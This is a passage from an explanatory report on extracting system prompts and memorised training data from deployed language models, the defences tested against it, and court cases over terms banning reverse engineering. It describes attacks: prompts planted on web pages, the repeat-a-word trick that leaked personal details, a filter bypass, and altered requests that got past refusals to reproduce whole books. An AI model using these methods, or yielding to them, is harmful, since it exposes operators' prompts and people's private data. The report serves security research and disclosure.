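The earlier attacks recovered no keywords in most of these tests. ExtraHero's similarity scores are high and nearly equal, but the share of keywords it recovered varies almost twentyfold. For SeeAct, it scored 0.78 on similarity but recovered only 4% of the keywords, so the similarity score alone would badly overstate what the attacker had learned. Li and colleagues attribute the low recovery to SeeAct's very wordy tool descriptions.

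GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may resist the attack better. But whatever the model, the attack reaches the agent through a web page it visits, and the page's owner may never have accepted the terms of service.

### Whether telling the model to keep quiet helps

The easiest defence is to add a line to the system prompt that forbids disclosure, but the two studies seem to disagree about how well this works. Zheng and colleagues found that a simple instruction reduced the quality of extractions by only 6.0%, while a 2,500-character version that described the known types of attack reduced it by 18.4%. Li and colleagues reported that all the attacks "largely degrade" under a similar instruction.

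Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The table gives both teams' results. The averages and percentage changes for Li and colleagues are calculated from their figures.

| Test | Measure | Without the instruction | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, simple instruction | Similarity | 0.719 | 0.676 | −6.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues, list of attacks | Similarity | 0.719 | 0.587 | −18.4% |
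| Li and colleagues, average of six attacks | Similarity | 0.604 | 0.562 | −6.9% |
| Li and colleagues, ExtraHero | Similarity | 0.814 | 0.726 | −10.8% |
| Li and colleagues, average of six attacks | Structural keywords | 19.1% | 9.0% | −53% |
| Li and colleagues, ExtraHero | Structural keywords | 49.9% | 14.6% | −71% |

The simple instruction had almost the same average effect on similarity in both studies. The large reduction appears only in the keywords, which Zheng and colleagues didn't count. A model told to keep its prompt secret apparently still describes its general purpose but reveals far fewer tool names and specific rules, which helps an operator whose prompt contains a valuable procedure.

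The prompts also differed. Zheng and colleagues built theirs from identities and general guidelines they had extracted earlier, such as being helpful and refusing to assist with violence. A model could describe itself in those terms without disclosing anything, so similarity could hardly fall much. They emphasise that similarity stayed above 0.5 under every defence, but they don't say how high it would have been for a model that had never received the prompt. Li and colleagues' prompts contained function names and numerical limits that a model could hardly guess.

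JustAsk can also change its approach after a refusal, whereas a refusal ended the attack in Li and colleagues' tests. None of the attacks in those tests had been designed to get around a defence. Both conditions make the instruction look more effective than it would be against a persistent person. The wording may have mattered too, since Zheng and colleagues' simple instruction was a polite request, while Li and colleagues told the model to ignore all requests for its configuration.

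The effect also varies between models. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the simple instruction reduced similarity for Grok 4.1 Fast from 0.790 to 0.682, but similarity for Claude Opus 4.5 rose slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616.

### Rewriting the prompt

An operator can also rewrite the prompt to make disclosure less likely. Sahu and colleagues gave their prompts to a reasoning model, which turned each loose request for confidentiality into explicit rules. The rules required the target model to refuse any request that would expose the secret and to put confidentiality above all the user's instructions. For the configuration format that had leaked 77% of the time, the average leak rate fell to 30%.

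Rewriting the system prompts cut the leak rate from 63% to 7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 87% to 61% for Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. The rewritten prompts didn't mention particular formats, which suggests they might also help against attacks nobody has tried yet. One weakness of the experiment is that the same model wrote the new prompts and judged whether they leaked.

Jawad and Brunel search for protective wording automatically. A model proposes five short texts to add to the end of the system prompt, and the researchers' software tests each one against 50 extraction requests and a set of ordinary questions. The model then sees which texts did best and proposes five more. The score to minimise is

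L = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β · r(a))

where r(a) is the ROUGE-L recall that request a achieves, the sum runs over all 50 requests and β is 10. This is close to the score of the most successful request, but it also rises when many requests succeed. If all 50 had the same recall r, L would equal r + ln(50)/10, or r + 0.39. The search stops when L is below 0.65 and answers to ordinary questions are at least 90% as good as before. With 50 equally successful requests, each would have to recover less than 26% of the prompt in order.

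The protective text goes at the end of the system prompt because models tend to give more weight to recent instructions. An attacker has the same advantage, since the user's message comes later still. Jawad and Brunel found that these requests extracted their unprotected prompts from GPT-4o nearly every time. They report that the protective text significantly reduced leaks without a loss of function. Other operators may not be able to reuse their wording, because the best text may depend on the prompt and the model.

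Some stronger defences hide the prompt's text from the model itself. ProxyPrompt replaces the text with optimised vectors that produce the same behaviour on ordinary questions but mean little to anyone who extracts them. This requires access to the model's weights, so a provider could offer it as a service, but the bank couldn't do it alone through a text API.

### Filtering replies and detecting attacks

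An operator can also check the model's output before the user sees it. The simplest filter compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks the reply if it repeats the prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares this filter with several other defences on four open-weight models. The table shows the results for LLaMA 3.2 against PLeak, an attack that automatically searches for requests that make a model reveal its prompt.

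| Defence | Exact matches | Semantic similarity | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Protective instructions before and after the user's text | 52% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Filter for replies that repeat the prompt | 3% | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| System prompt rewritten in obscure form | 1% | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| PromptKeeper, which replaces suspicious replies | 0% | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| AdvGuard, which blocks suspicious queries | 0% | 0.16 | 0.21 |

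The filter stopped nearly all exact copies but let through a lot of partial and reworded text. A user could also defeat a filter that looks only for the original words by asking for a translation or an encoded version. PromptKeeper instead uses a statistical test to decide whether the system prompt has influenced a reply too much. If so, it generates a new reply with a dummy prompt, so an attacker may extract the wrong text.

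Nayan and colleagues' defence, AdvGuard, analyses only the user's queries. A classifier first scores each query and blocks obvious extraction attempts. The system then links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same request builds a large cluster of linked queries. If the total similarity within a cluster is unusually high, a neural network classifies the pattern of links as either extraction or ordinary work, such as repeatedly revising a letter.

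The researchers mixed queries from four attacks with nine times as many ordinary ones. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. It had the clearest advantage against LeakAgent, an attack that learns from earlier attempts. It caught at least 94% of LeakAgent's queries, compared with about 35% and 71% for two existing tools that judge one query at a time. AdvGuard added about 33 milliseconds per query.

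These figures would look different in practice, where most queries are probably honest. If one query in 10,000 were an extraction attempt and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest queries, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real attempt. AdvGuard refuses all further queries in a session after its network detects an attack, and a bank would probably not want to cut off that many customers to protect a prompt.

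AdvGuard also doesn't look for a pattern in a cluster until it contains 30 queries, whereas most of the models in Zheng and colleagues' study answered the first request. Until then, AdvGuard relies on its classifier, which caught over 95% of attack queries in one set of tests but only 69% in another. Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who spread their queries over several accounts. They also exclude instructions that reach the model through documents or tools, so AdvGuard wouldn't necessarily detect an attack like the one Li and colleagues placed on a web page.

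The same limits affect enforcement of the terms of service, since a user who gets the prompt with one ordinary-looking question leaves very little evidence. Operators can make extraction slower and less exact, but none of these defences justifies putting a password or a customer's data in a system prompt. Sahu and colleagues warn that some prompts contain such secrets, although Zheng and colleagues say this is rare in real products.

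## Recovering training data from a deployed model

A deployed model can copy its system prompt because the prompt is in its input. It no longer has access to its training documents, yet it can still reproduce some of them word for word. Researchers call this memorisation, meaning that the weights contain enough information about a particular text for the model to generate it again.

Training a language model raises the probability it assigns to each next token in its training documents. For most text this teaches the model general patterns, but a passage that appears many times can become so probable that the model produces it almost exactly. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models reproduce more of their training data. It estimated that verbatim text took up about 10% of the capacity of GPT-Neo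 6B, an open model with 6 billion weights.

### What counts as extraction

Researchers test for memorisation in two main ways. If they have the training data, they can give the model the start of a passage, usually 50 tokens, and check whether it produces the next 50. An attacker who doesn't have the data needs some other prompt that makes the model produce it. In both cases, as Zhao and colleagues define it, extraction succeeds when

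sim(M(p), d) > τ

where M(p) is the model's answer to prompt p, d is a text from the training data, sim measures how alike the two are and τ is a threshold. As with system prompts, the strictest rule is an exact match.

The two tests recover overlapping but different sets of training passages. Given the openings of passages in one sample, GPT-Neo 6B correctly completed 5,010 of them. Only 1,799 of these (36%) also appeared in the several hundred billion tokens of output that Nasr and colleagues collected by prompting the model with random snippets of Wikipedia. Another 618 passages appeared only in that output.

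Whole books need a more flexible rule, because a model may copy a chapter and still get a word wrong here and there. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, first find every run of words that matches the book in the same order. They join runs separated by no more than two words and discard anything shorter than 20 words. Then they join again across gaps of up to ten words and discard anything shorter than 100. The score is

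recall = (matching words in the remaining passages) / (words in the book)

Suppose the book is a 1,000-word story. The model reproduces 70 words exactly, gets one wrong, reproduces 45 more, changes eight and reproduces another 30. Several pages later it reproduces a run of 60. The first round joins the runs of 70 and 45, and the second adds the run of 30, making a passage with 145 matching words. The run of 60 is too short to count on its own, so the score is 14.5%.

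Nasr and colleagues would have counted that run of 60, because they accept any exact match of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. To set this minimum, they compared recent news articles with an older training set, found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe.

### What came out of ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr and colleagues first prompted gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, with random snippets of text. It seemed to have memorised almost nothing, since only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to a passage they could match. The model had been trained to answer like an assistant, so it replied to the snippets instead of continuing them.

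The researchers then discovered that asking the model to repeat a single word endlessly could stop this behavior. After a few hundred repetitions, the model often drifted into other text, most of it nonsense but some of it copied from the training data. This prompt made it produce training data about 150 times as often as before. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, computer code and a person's email signature with contact details.

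OpenAI hadn't published the training data, so the team compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text. In a sample of 494 outputs, this method identified only 70 as copies, while a manual web search found 150.

The researchers also checked 15,000 of the outputs for personal information and found memorised examples in 16.9%. When an output appeared to contain personal information, the information was real 86% of the time. The 16.9% figure comes from outputs produced during an attack, so it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see a stranger's phone number.

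The results also suggest that ordinary testing can miss memorised text. The team took the 1,000 longest passages it had extracted and gave gpt-3.5-turbo all but the last 50 tokens of each. The model completed 3.5% exactly, while a related model with less chat training completed 75%. Chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it, so an outsider who tested only the chatbot this way would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

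### When repeating a word became a breach

Nasr and colleagues found the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. Within days of publication, ChatGPT was flagging requests for endless repetition as a violation, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service*. The warning said only that such a request "may violate our content policy or terms of service", and Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* noted that the terms didn't explicitly prohibit it. Chakravarti (2023), in *ChatGPT will take serious offense if you ask it to repeat*, reported that OpenAI had last updated its rules in March, before the team found the flaw.

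OpenAI could have relied on the general clause against discovering "underlying components", but it is unclear whether a memorised email signature is a component of ChatGPT. A user who asked ChatGPT to repeat a word for fun could not have learned from the contract that this was forbidden.

The warning accompanied a filter, but *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) recounts how Dropbox engineers soon found a variant of the attack that got past it. They recovered part of a software manual from GPT-3.5 and, less reliably, a passage of the Bible from GPT-4. Dropbox reported this to OpenAI on 24 January 2024, and OpenAI had extended the filter by 29 January. OpenAI also confirmed the flaws and let Dropbox publish early. The contract hadn't stopped the second attack, and OpenAI learned of the gap because a customer had looked for it.

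### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue it word for word. If it did, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

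| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, which is still in copyright in the United States, and of two older books in the public domain. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% or less, even though the team had chosen books that an open-weight model was known to have memorised. The team recovered nothing from a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it. This supports the view that the long matches came from training data and not from lucky guesses.

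The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and reported the best run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it produced more of the books when the researchers started again at each chapter and retried after refusals. Google's service sometimes returned empty replies with a notice about copyrighted material until the researchers changed the settings. So even the models that needed no jailbreak at the start had some protection.

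The team notified all four companies on 9 September 2025. When the 90 days ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four systems and may behave differently.

The results matter because they show that the weights of these models contained long passages from particular books, a fact their providers had not disclosed. The method is not a practical means of piracy, since there are easier and cheaper ways to pirate Harry Potter than spending $120 to extract it from a chatbot.

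### Measuring the risk in queries

A failed attack may mean only that the attacker used the wrong prompt or settings. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) therefore proposes measuring how much work extraction would take. It defines an API as (l, b)-inextractable if any outsider would need at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any protected run of l tokens. With b = 20, that is about a million queries.

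Their estimate uses the rank of each correct token among the model's candidates. A token in r-th place can't have a probability above 1/r, since at least r − 1 others are as likely or likelier. Take a protected phrase of four tokens that rank first, first, second and fourth after a given prompt. The chance of producing the whole phrase in one attempt is at most

1 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8

so an attacker using that prompt would need at least eight attempts on average, or 2³. The limit holds at any temperature, because changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the candidates. To protect the phrase fully, the provider would have to consider the worst prompt an attacker might choose.

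This differs from the more common privacy tests, which measure how easily someone can tell whether a model was trained on a given text. Differential privacy, for example, is a training method that limits how much any one record can change the model. Liu, Evans and Xiong prove that a model can pass such a test and still be open to extraction, or fail it and still be hard to extract from. Suppose training raises the chance of producing a private email from one in a billion to one in a million. The thousandfold rise is strong evidence that the email was in the data, but an attacker would still need about a million attempts to extract it. The chance of producing a famous line from a novel might rise from 50% to 60%, which reveals little about the training data, even though anyone can extract the line.

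The provider can calculate these ranks for every token, but customers usually can't, because APIs return at most a short list of probabilities and, according to the paper, Claude and GPT-5 return none. Outsiders can still attack a model and report any training data they recover, but they would have to trust the provider's figures for how much more the model contains.

### Text that belongs to someone else

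The provider creates a model's weights and an operator writes its system prompt, but other people wrote much of the training data and may want to know whether the model contains it. An author who suspects copying may have no better evidence than the model's output. In 2025, two US judges ruling in cases against Anthropic and Meta found that training on books can be fair use. Ahmed and colleagues note that both judges remarked on the lack of compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' books.

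When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached as evidence examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, accusing the newspaper of having "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and used deceptive prompts that violated the terms of use. The Times replied in March that it had only prompted the product with the opening words of its own articles to look for evidence of copying.

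Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims proceed in April 2025 without having to decide whether the newspaper had broken the terms, because OpenAI's motion rested on other grounds, such as the time limit for suing. The accusation came up again when the Times and other publishers asked for 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, partly to show that ordinary users could get copied text without any hacking. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand them over, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Neither ruling settled the argument about the terms. The order gave the publishers evidence that doesn't depend on their own prompts, but it somewhat reduced the privacy of users who have no part in the dispute.

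### The Munich ruling

In Germany, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. GEMA's lawyers used customised versions of ChatGPT with web search turned off and asked simple questions, such as what the words of a song were. The answers came close to the original lyrics. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that OpenAI argued its models store statistical patterns rather than specific texts, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce.

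The Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA on 11 November 2025. The official text, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats lyrics memorised in a model's weights as a copy under German law, even if nobody can identify which weights contain them. The court established memorisation by comparing the original lyrics with the answers to simple prompts. The parties agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, so GEMA didn't have to prove that.

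German law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied this exception to assembling the training data but not to the training itself. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, pay damages and disclose its related revenue. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000.

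The court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers because OpenAI controls the system. It accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who "provokes" an output, but said that simple questions don't count as provocation. The 5,179 altered requests that Ahmed and colleagues sent to GPT-4.1 might. Under this reasoning, a rights holder has a stronger case if it obtained the output with simple questions, and a provider can more easily argue that the user is responsible if its model refuses such questions.

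OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and there was still no final decision on 31 July 2026, when Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* reported on a related case. In the related case, the chamber whose ruling OpenAI had appealed ruled mostly for GEMA against Suno, which makes a music generator. GEMA had entered a song's original lyrics, its title and a style, but nothing about the melody. Suno blamed the outputs on complex prompts that GEMA had refined over many attempts, DATEV reports. The Suno ruling isn't final either. A British court reached a different conclusion about whether a model stores its training data, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images.

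### Whom the ban protects

A ban on extraction does little to protect people whose personal details are in the training data, since a contract is unlikely to deter a fraudster looking for phone numbers. OpenAI's filters protected these people better in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI improved them because outsiders had tested the model and reported what they found. Removing personal details before training would be better still, since a model can't reproduce details it never processed. Nasr and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents only slightly reduced the amount of training data they could extract from one family of models, probably because it missed many repeated passages.

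For authors and publishers, the ban is mostly an obstacle. They can ask a court to order disclosure, but they usually need some evidence before they sue, and the provider can close their accounts while they collect it. Filters also make it harder to prove that a model contains a copy of their work. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that providers may comply with the ruling by blocking reproductions, among other measures. Blocking would stop the chatbot from distributing the lyrics, but the copy would remain in the weights.

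The provider gains the most from the ban. It has a legitimate interest in hiding its choice of training data from competitors, although scattered passages reveal only a little of that choice. When a passage comes from a widely sold novel, the text is no secret, and the ban can conceal only that the provider trained on it. A breach of the terms also gives the provider grounds to challenge the evidence, as OpenAI did in New York. That argument is weakest when a simple question is enough to retrieve the text, as in Munich.

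## Whether a contract can forbid reverse engineering

In defending against a copyright claim, OpenAI accused The New York Times of breaking its terms, but no court has ruled on the accusation. A provider that sued a user for breach would have to prove that the user agreed to the terms and that a clause prohibited the user's conduct. To recover money, it would also have to prove how much the breach cost it. The user could argue that the clause is invalid. That defense would rest mainly on federal copyright law in the United States and on a directive about software in the European Union.

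### Proving a breach

Agreement is usually the easiest step. US courts enforce "clickwrap" contracts, which the user accepts by pressing a button. They generally don't enforce "browsewrap" contracts, which a company only posts on its site. Some sign-in pages fall between the two, with a notice next to the button saying that signing in means accepting the terms. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that ChatGPT used this middle form and that Anthropic required people to accept its terms when they opened a Claude account. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think any provider could easily meet the courts' standard. In October 2024, though, people could still use a version of ChatGPT without logging in.

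The provider must also show that its terms cover what the user did. In January 2024 a federal judge in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects public web pages in bulk, because Meta's terms did not cover reading public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. A provider could face the same problem if a researcher with an account tested the model through another website. Courts also tend to interpret an ambiguous clause against the company that wrote it, which matters for a word as vague as "components".

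Loss is harder to prove. X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued Bright Data in 2023 for collecting and selling public posts. Judge William Alsup dismissed the case in May 2024. He ruled that even if X could prove a breach, it would have to show how the scraping had harmed it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*. X then alleged that scrapers had slowed the site and caused server failures, and that it had spent millions of dollars on extra capacity to prevent worse problems. In November, Alsup accepted that these allegations were enough for a claim about access to X's servers, according to MediaPost's *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules*.

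Few people who study a model cause harm of that kind. RAND put the cost of a 2023 model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so printing a 2,000-token system prompt would cost the provider less than a cent. An attack like NightVision would put a real load on the servers, but the attacker would have paid for the computing. The provider's most serious loss would be sales lost to a copycat, and it would have to show that the breach caused that loss.

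X has tried to avoid this difficulty by setting damages in advance. Under its November 2024 terms, anyone who collects more than a million posts in a day owes $15,000 per million. Courts enforce such sums if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if they are a penalty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms set no such sum. Anthropic's users agree in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm, but a judge may still want evidence of it.

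### People who never agreed

A contract binds only the people who made it. In a 1996 case about a telephone database on CD-ROM, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that someone who found the disc in the street would not be subject to the licence inside the box. A person who reads a leaked system prompt on a website is in the same position.

The same is true of a developer who downloads a public collection of ChatGPT's answers and trains a model on it. OpenAI might have a claim against whoever collected the answers, but Henderson and Lemley point out that providers generally let users share output. The collector may also be a student with no money to pay damages.

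A provider has a better claim against an outsider who arranged the breach. Someone who knows about the contract and pays a subscriber to break it may be liable for interfering with it, but someone who merely comes across the result of the breach is not liable on that ground.

Copyright, unlike a contract, can be enforced against people who never agreed to the provider's terms. A company that owned the copyright in its model's weights or answers could sue anyone who copied them, but it is doubtful that providers own the copyright in either.

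### Copyright in weights and answers

Henderson and Lemley argue that nobody has copyright in most of what an AI model produces. The US Copyright Office said in March 2023 that it would not register work that a machine produces without creative input from a human author. It compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. If anyone can claim authorship of an answer, it is more likely the user than the provider, and OpenAI assigns any rights in the answers to its users.

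They extend this reasoning to weights. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but the training process determines each number. Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and weights mostly serve to make a machine work in a certain way.

One objection is that courts protect object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though people can't easily read it either. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. A provider could also claim the weights as a protected compilation of its training data, but filtering whatever it could collect from the web may not be creative enough. The provider would also be conceding that the model contains its training data, as authors and publishers allege in suits against AI companies and as the Munich court found in GEMA's case against OpenAI.

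This view of weights is a prediction based on rulings about other subjects. A court might decide otherwise if it found enough human choice in the later stages of training, when developers select examples and correct the model's behaviour over many rounds.

A system prompt is different because a person usually writes it. A long one may well qualify as a literary work, though copyright would protect its wording and not the procedure it describes.

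If Henderson and Lemley are right about weights and answers, a provider has to rely mainly on its contract, along with trade secret and computer-access law. They found that no provider had yet sued for damages or an injunction over these terms. In 2023, Meta did send copyright notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but it gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

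### When copyright law overrides a contract

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. A defendant accused of breaking a promise not to copy some text can therefore argue that the promise creates such a right. Courts then look for an "extra element" that makes the claim different in kind from copyright infringement, and they disagree about whether the promise itself is enough.

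Preemption also applies to some material that copyright doesn't protect, such as a collection of facts. Otherwise a state could let companies own what Congress had deliberately left free for anyone to use. So a provider can't avoid preemption by pointing out that nobody owns the copyright in its model's answers.

Judges can also ask whether enforcing the contract would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. Courts have used this test, called conflict preemption, much less often.

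The federal appeals courts, known as circuits, have reached different results. Most of them set the law for lower courts in one region.

| Case | Court | What the contract restricted | Did the court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault v. Quaid (1988) | Fifth Circuit | Decompiling a copy-protection program | No |
| ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996) | Seventh Circuit | Commercial use of a telephone database | Yes |
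| Bowers v. Baystate (2003) | Federal Circuit | Reverse engineering a design tool | Yes |
| ML Genius v. Google (2022) | Second Circuit | Copying lyrics from a website | No |
| X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024) | District court, San Francisco | Scraping and selling public posts | Not against copying; a claim over access could proceed |

ProCD, the maker of the database in Easterbrook's example, had spent more than $10 million compiling listings from over 3,000 directories. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheap consumer version and offered the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses. The court assumed nobody had copyright in the listings, but still enforced the licence. Easterbrook reasoned that copyright restricts everyone, while a contract restricts only the people who agree to it, so the two rights aren't equivalent. Like ProCD's listings, a chatbot's answers are expensive to produce,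 probably not protected by copyright, and sold on conditions. Under this ruling, a provider could probably enforce its bans on reverse engineering and building competing models against its own customers.

Bowers is the closest of the five to a reverse-engineering clause in a model's terms. Harold Bowers sold an add-on for computer-aided design software under a licence that forbade reverse engineering. Baystate studied the product and released a competitor. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, applied First Circuit law and upheld about $3.8 million in damages for breach of contract. The case shows that a company can prove a substantial loss when the party that broke the contract sells a rival product. Judge Timothy Dyk dissented on the contract claim, arguing that a state shouldn't let a seller use a take-it-or-leave-it licence to remove rights that copyright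 law gives the public.

Dyk relied on Vault, which is weaker support for users than the table suggests. Louisiana had passed a statute that expressly let software companies forbid decompiling. The Fifth Circuit held that federal law displaced that part of the statute, so Vault couldn't enforce its clause. The court did not rule on a ban that depended only on ordinary contract law. A user could cite Vault against a provider's clause, but mostly by analogy.

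In ML Genius, the website Genius accused Google of copying song lyrics that Genius's users had transcribed. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms. The Second Circuit ruled that the claim was about control over copying, which copyright law governs. Henderson and Lemley consider the case almost identical to distillation, in which a provider also tries to control the copying of text it doesn't own. The court issued its ruling as a summary order, which doesn't bind later panels. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, leaving in place the disagreement between circuits that Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) describes.

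Genius is a weaker comparison for a clause that forbids discovering how a model is built. Someone who calculates a hidden dimension from log-probabilities may copy nothing except numbers, and the provider objects to what the person learned. A court could decide that this differs from copying and enforce the clause, while refusing to enforce a ban on training with the same model's answers.

Judge Alsup found conflict preemption in the X case for three reasons. X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, but was trying to exclude others as if it owned them. Its terms would also have left no room for fair use and restricted material that Congress left free, such as user names and likes. He distinguished X's terms, which apply to hundreds of millions of people, from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated businesses. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on training competing models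 fails on all the same grounds.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, law professor Guy Rub welcomed the decision and noted that conflict preemption avoids a series of Ninth Circuit rulings that favour enforcement under the older test. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where Anthropic's terms send consumer disputes. When Alsup let X revive its claim about access in November 2024, he again rejected the claim about copying, according to *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data* (2025), on the same blog. The companies then settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Settles Data Scraping Dispute Against Israeli Data Firm*. Alsup's reasoning therefore doesn't bind other judges.

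### The case for enforcement

Henderson and Lemley concede that courts may enforce some terms against people who actually agreed to them, especially in circuits that follow ProCD. Rub counted five such circuits in 2017, including the Ninth. There are other reasons to doubt that preemption would defeat a provider's contract claim.

X's posts were already public, and Bright Data could read them without an account. A model produces each answer for one customer, who has usually accepted terms and may be paying. Providers could therefore argue that they aren't restricting anything that was open to everyone. Courts have also been less willing to find preemption where a contract includes a promise to pay, though a promise not to reverse engineer is separate from the promise to pay for a subscription.

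A legal commentary on JD Supra questions Alsup's third reason, saying it is unclear how material outside copyright can be a basis for copyright preemption. The Eleventh Circuit reached a similar conclusion in 2004, when it allowed a claim for taking ideas to proceed. Henderson and Lemley call that decision inconsistent with the statute and hope other courts will ignore it, but a provider can still cite it as precedent.

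Courts may also be more willing to enforce some clauses than others. They have more reason to enforce a ban on impersonating people or writing malicious code, because it protects interests that have little to do with copying. The ban on competing models is the most vulnerable. California law voids many agreements that restrain someone from doing business, and Henderson and Lemley think the ban is anticompetitive on its face. But the California Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that judges should weigh restraints between businesses case by case, so a provider can argue that the clause protects its investment.

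No court seems to have issued a judgment yet on these clauses in a major provider's terms. Anthropic accused Chinese companies in 2026 of breaching its terms, but Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* notes that Anthropic didn't accuse them of anything definitively illegal. OpenEvidence did sue over prompt extraction, and its case centred on trade secrets.

A lawsuit by a supplier of training data may be a clearer test of contract law. Fastcase, a legal publisher, has sued Alexi, which makes an AI tool for legal research, over a 2021 licence. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), Fastcase claims that Alexi used its database to train and run a competing product, although the licence allowed the database to be used only for another purpose. Fastcase wants damages, Alexi's profits and the destruction of the model's weights,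 according to LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*. Alexi denies any breach. The licence was between two businesses, so a win for Fastcase would be weak evidence that courts will enforce terms that millions of consumers accept.

AI companies also have a reason to avoid testing their terms in court. They train on material from websites whose terms may forbid it. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in June 2025 for breach of its user agreement. Preemption is a useful defence in such cases, but every ruling that strengthens it also makes AI companies' own terms harder to enforce. Terms can still influence people without a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley cite research by legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to contracts even when a court would not enforce them.

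### What EU law guarantees

The EU's Software Directive (2009/24/EC) is the basis for the exceptions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. Its Article 5(3) gives the right to study how a program works only to people who have the right to use a copy of it, and only while they are running it or using it in other permitted ways.

Article 6 sets stricter conditions for decompiling. It must be necessary to make other software work with the program, the information must not already be readily available, and the user may decompile only the parts needed for that purpose. The user may not use the results to write a program that is substantially similar in its expression. Article 8 voids contract terms that contradict these rights.

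The leading case concerns SAS Institute, an American maker of statistical software. World Programming, a British company, acquired a version of SAS's software meant for learning. It ran the software, studied how it behaved, and wrote a competing program that could run scripts customers had written for SAS. It didn't have the source code and didn't decompile the software. In 2012 the EU Court of Justice held that copyright in a program doesn't cover its functions, its programming language or the format of its data files. It also held that SAS couldn't use its licence to stop a customer from working out the program's underlying ideas while using it in permitted ways.

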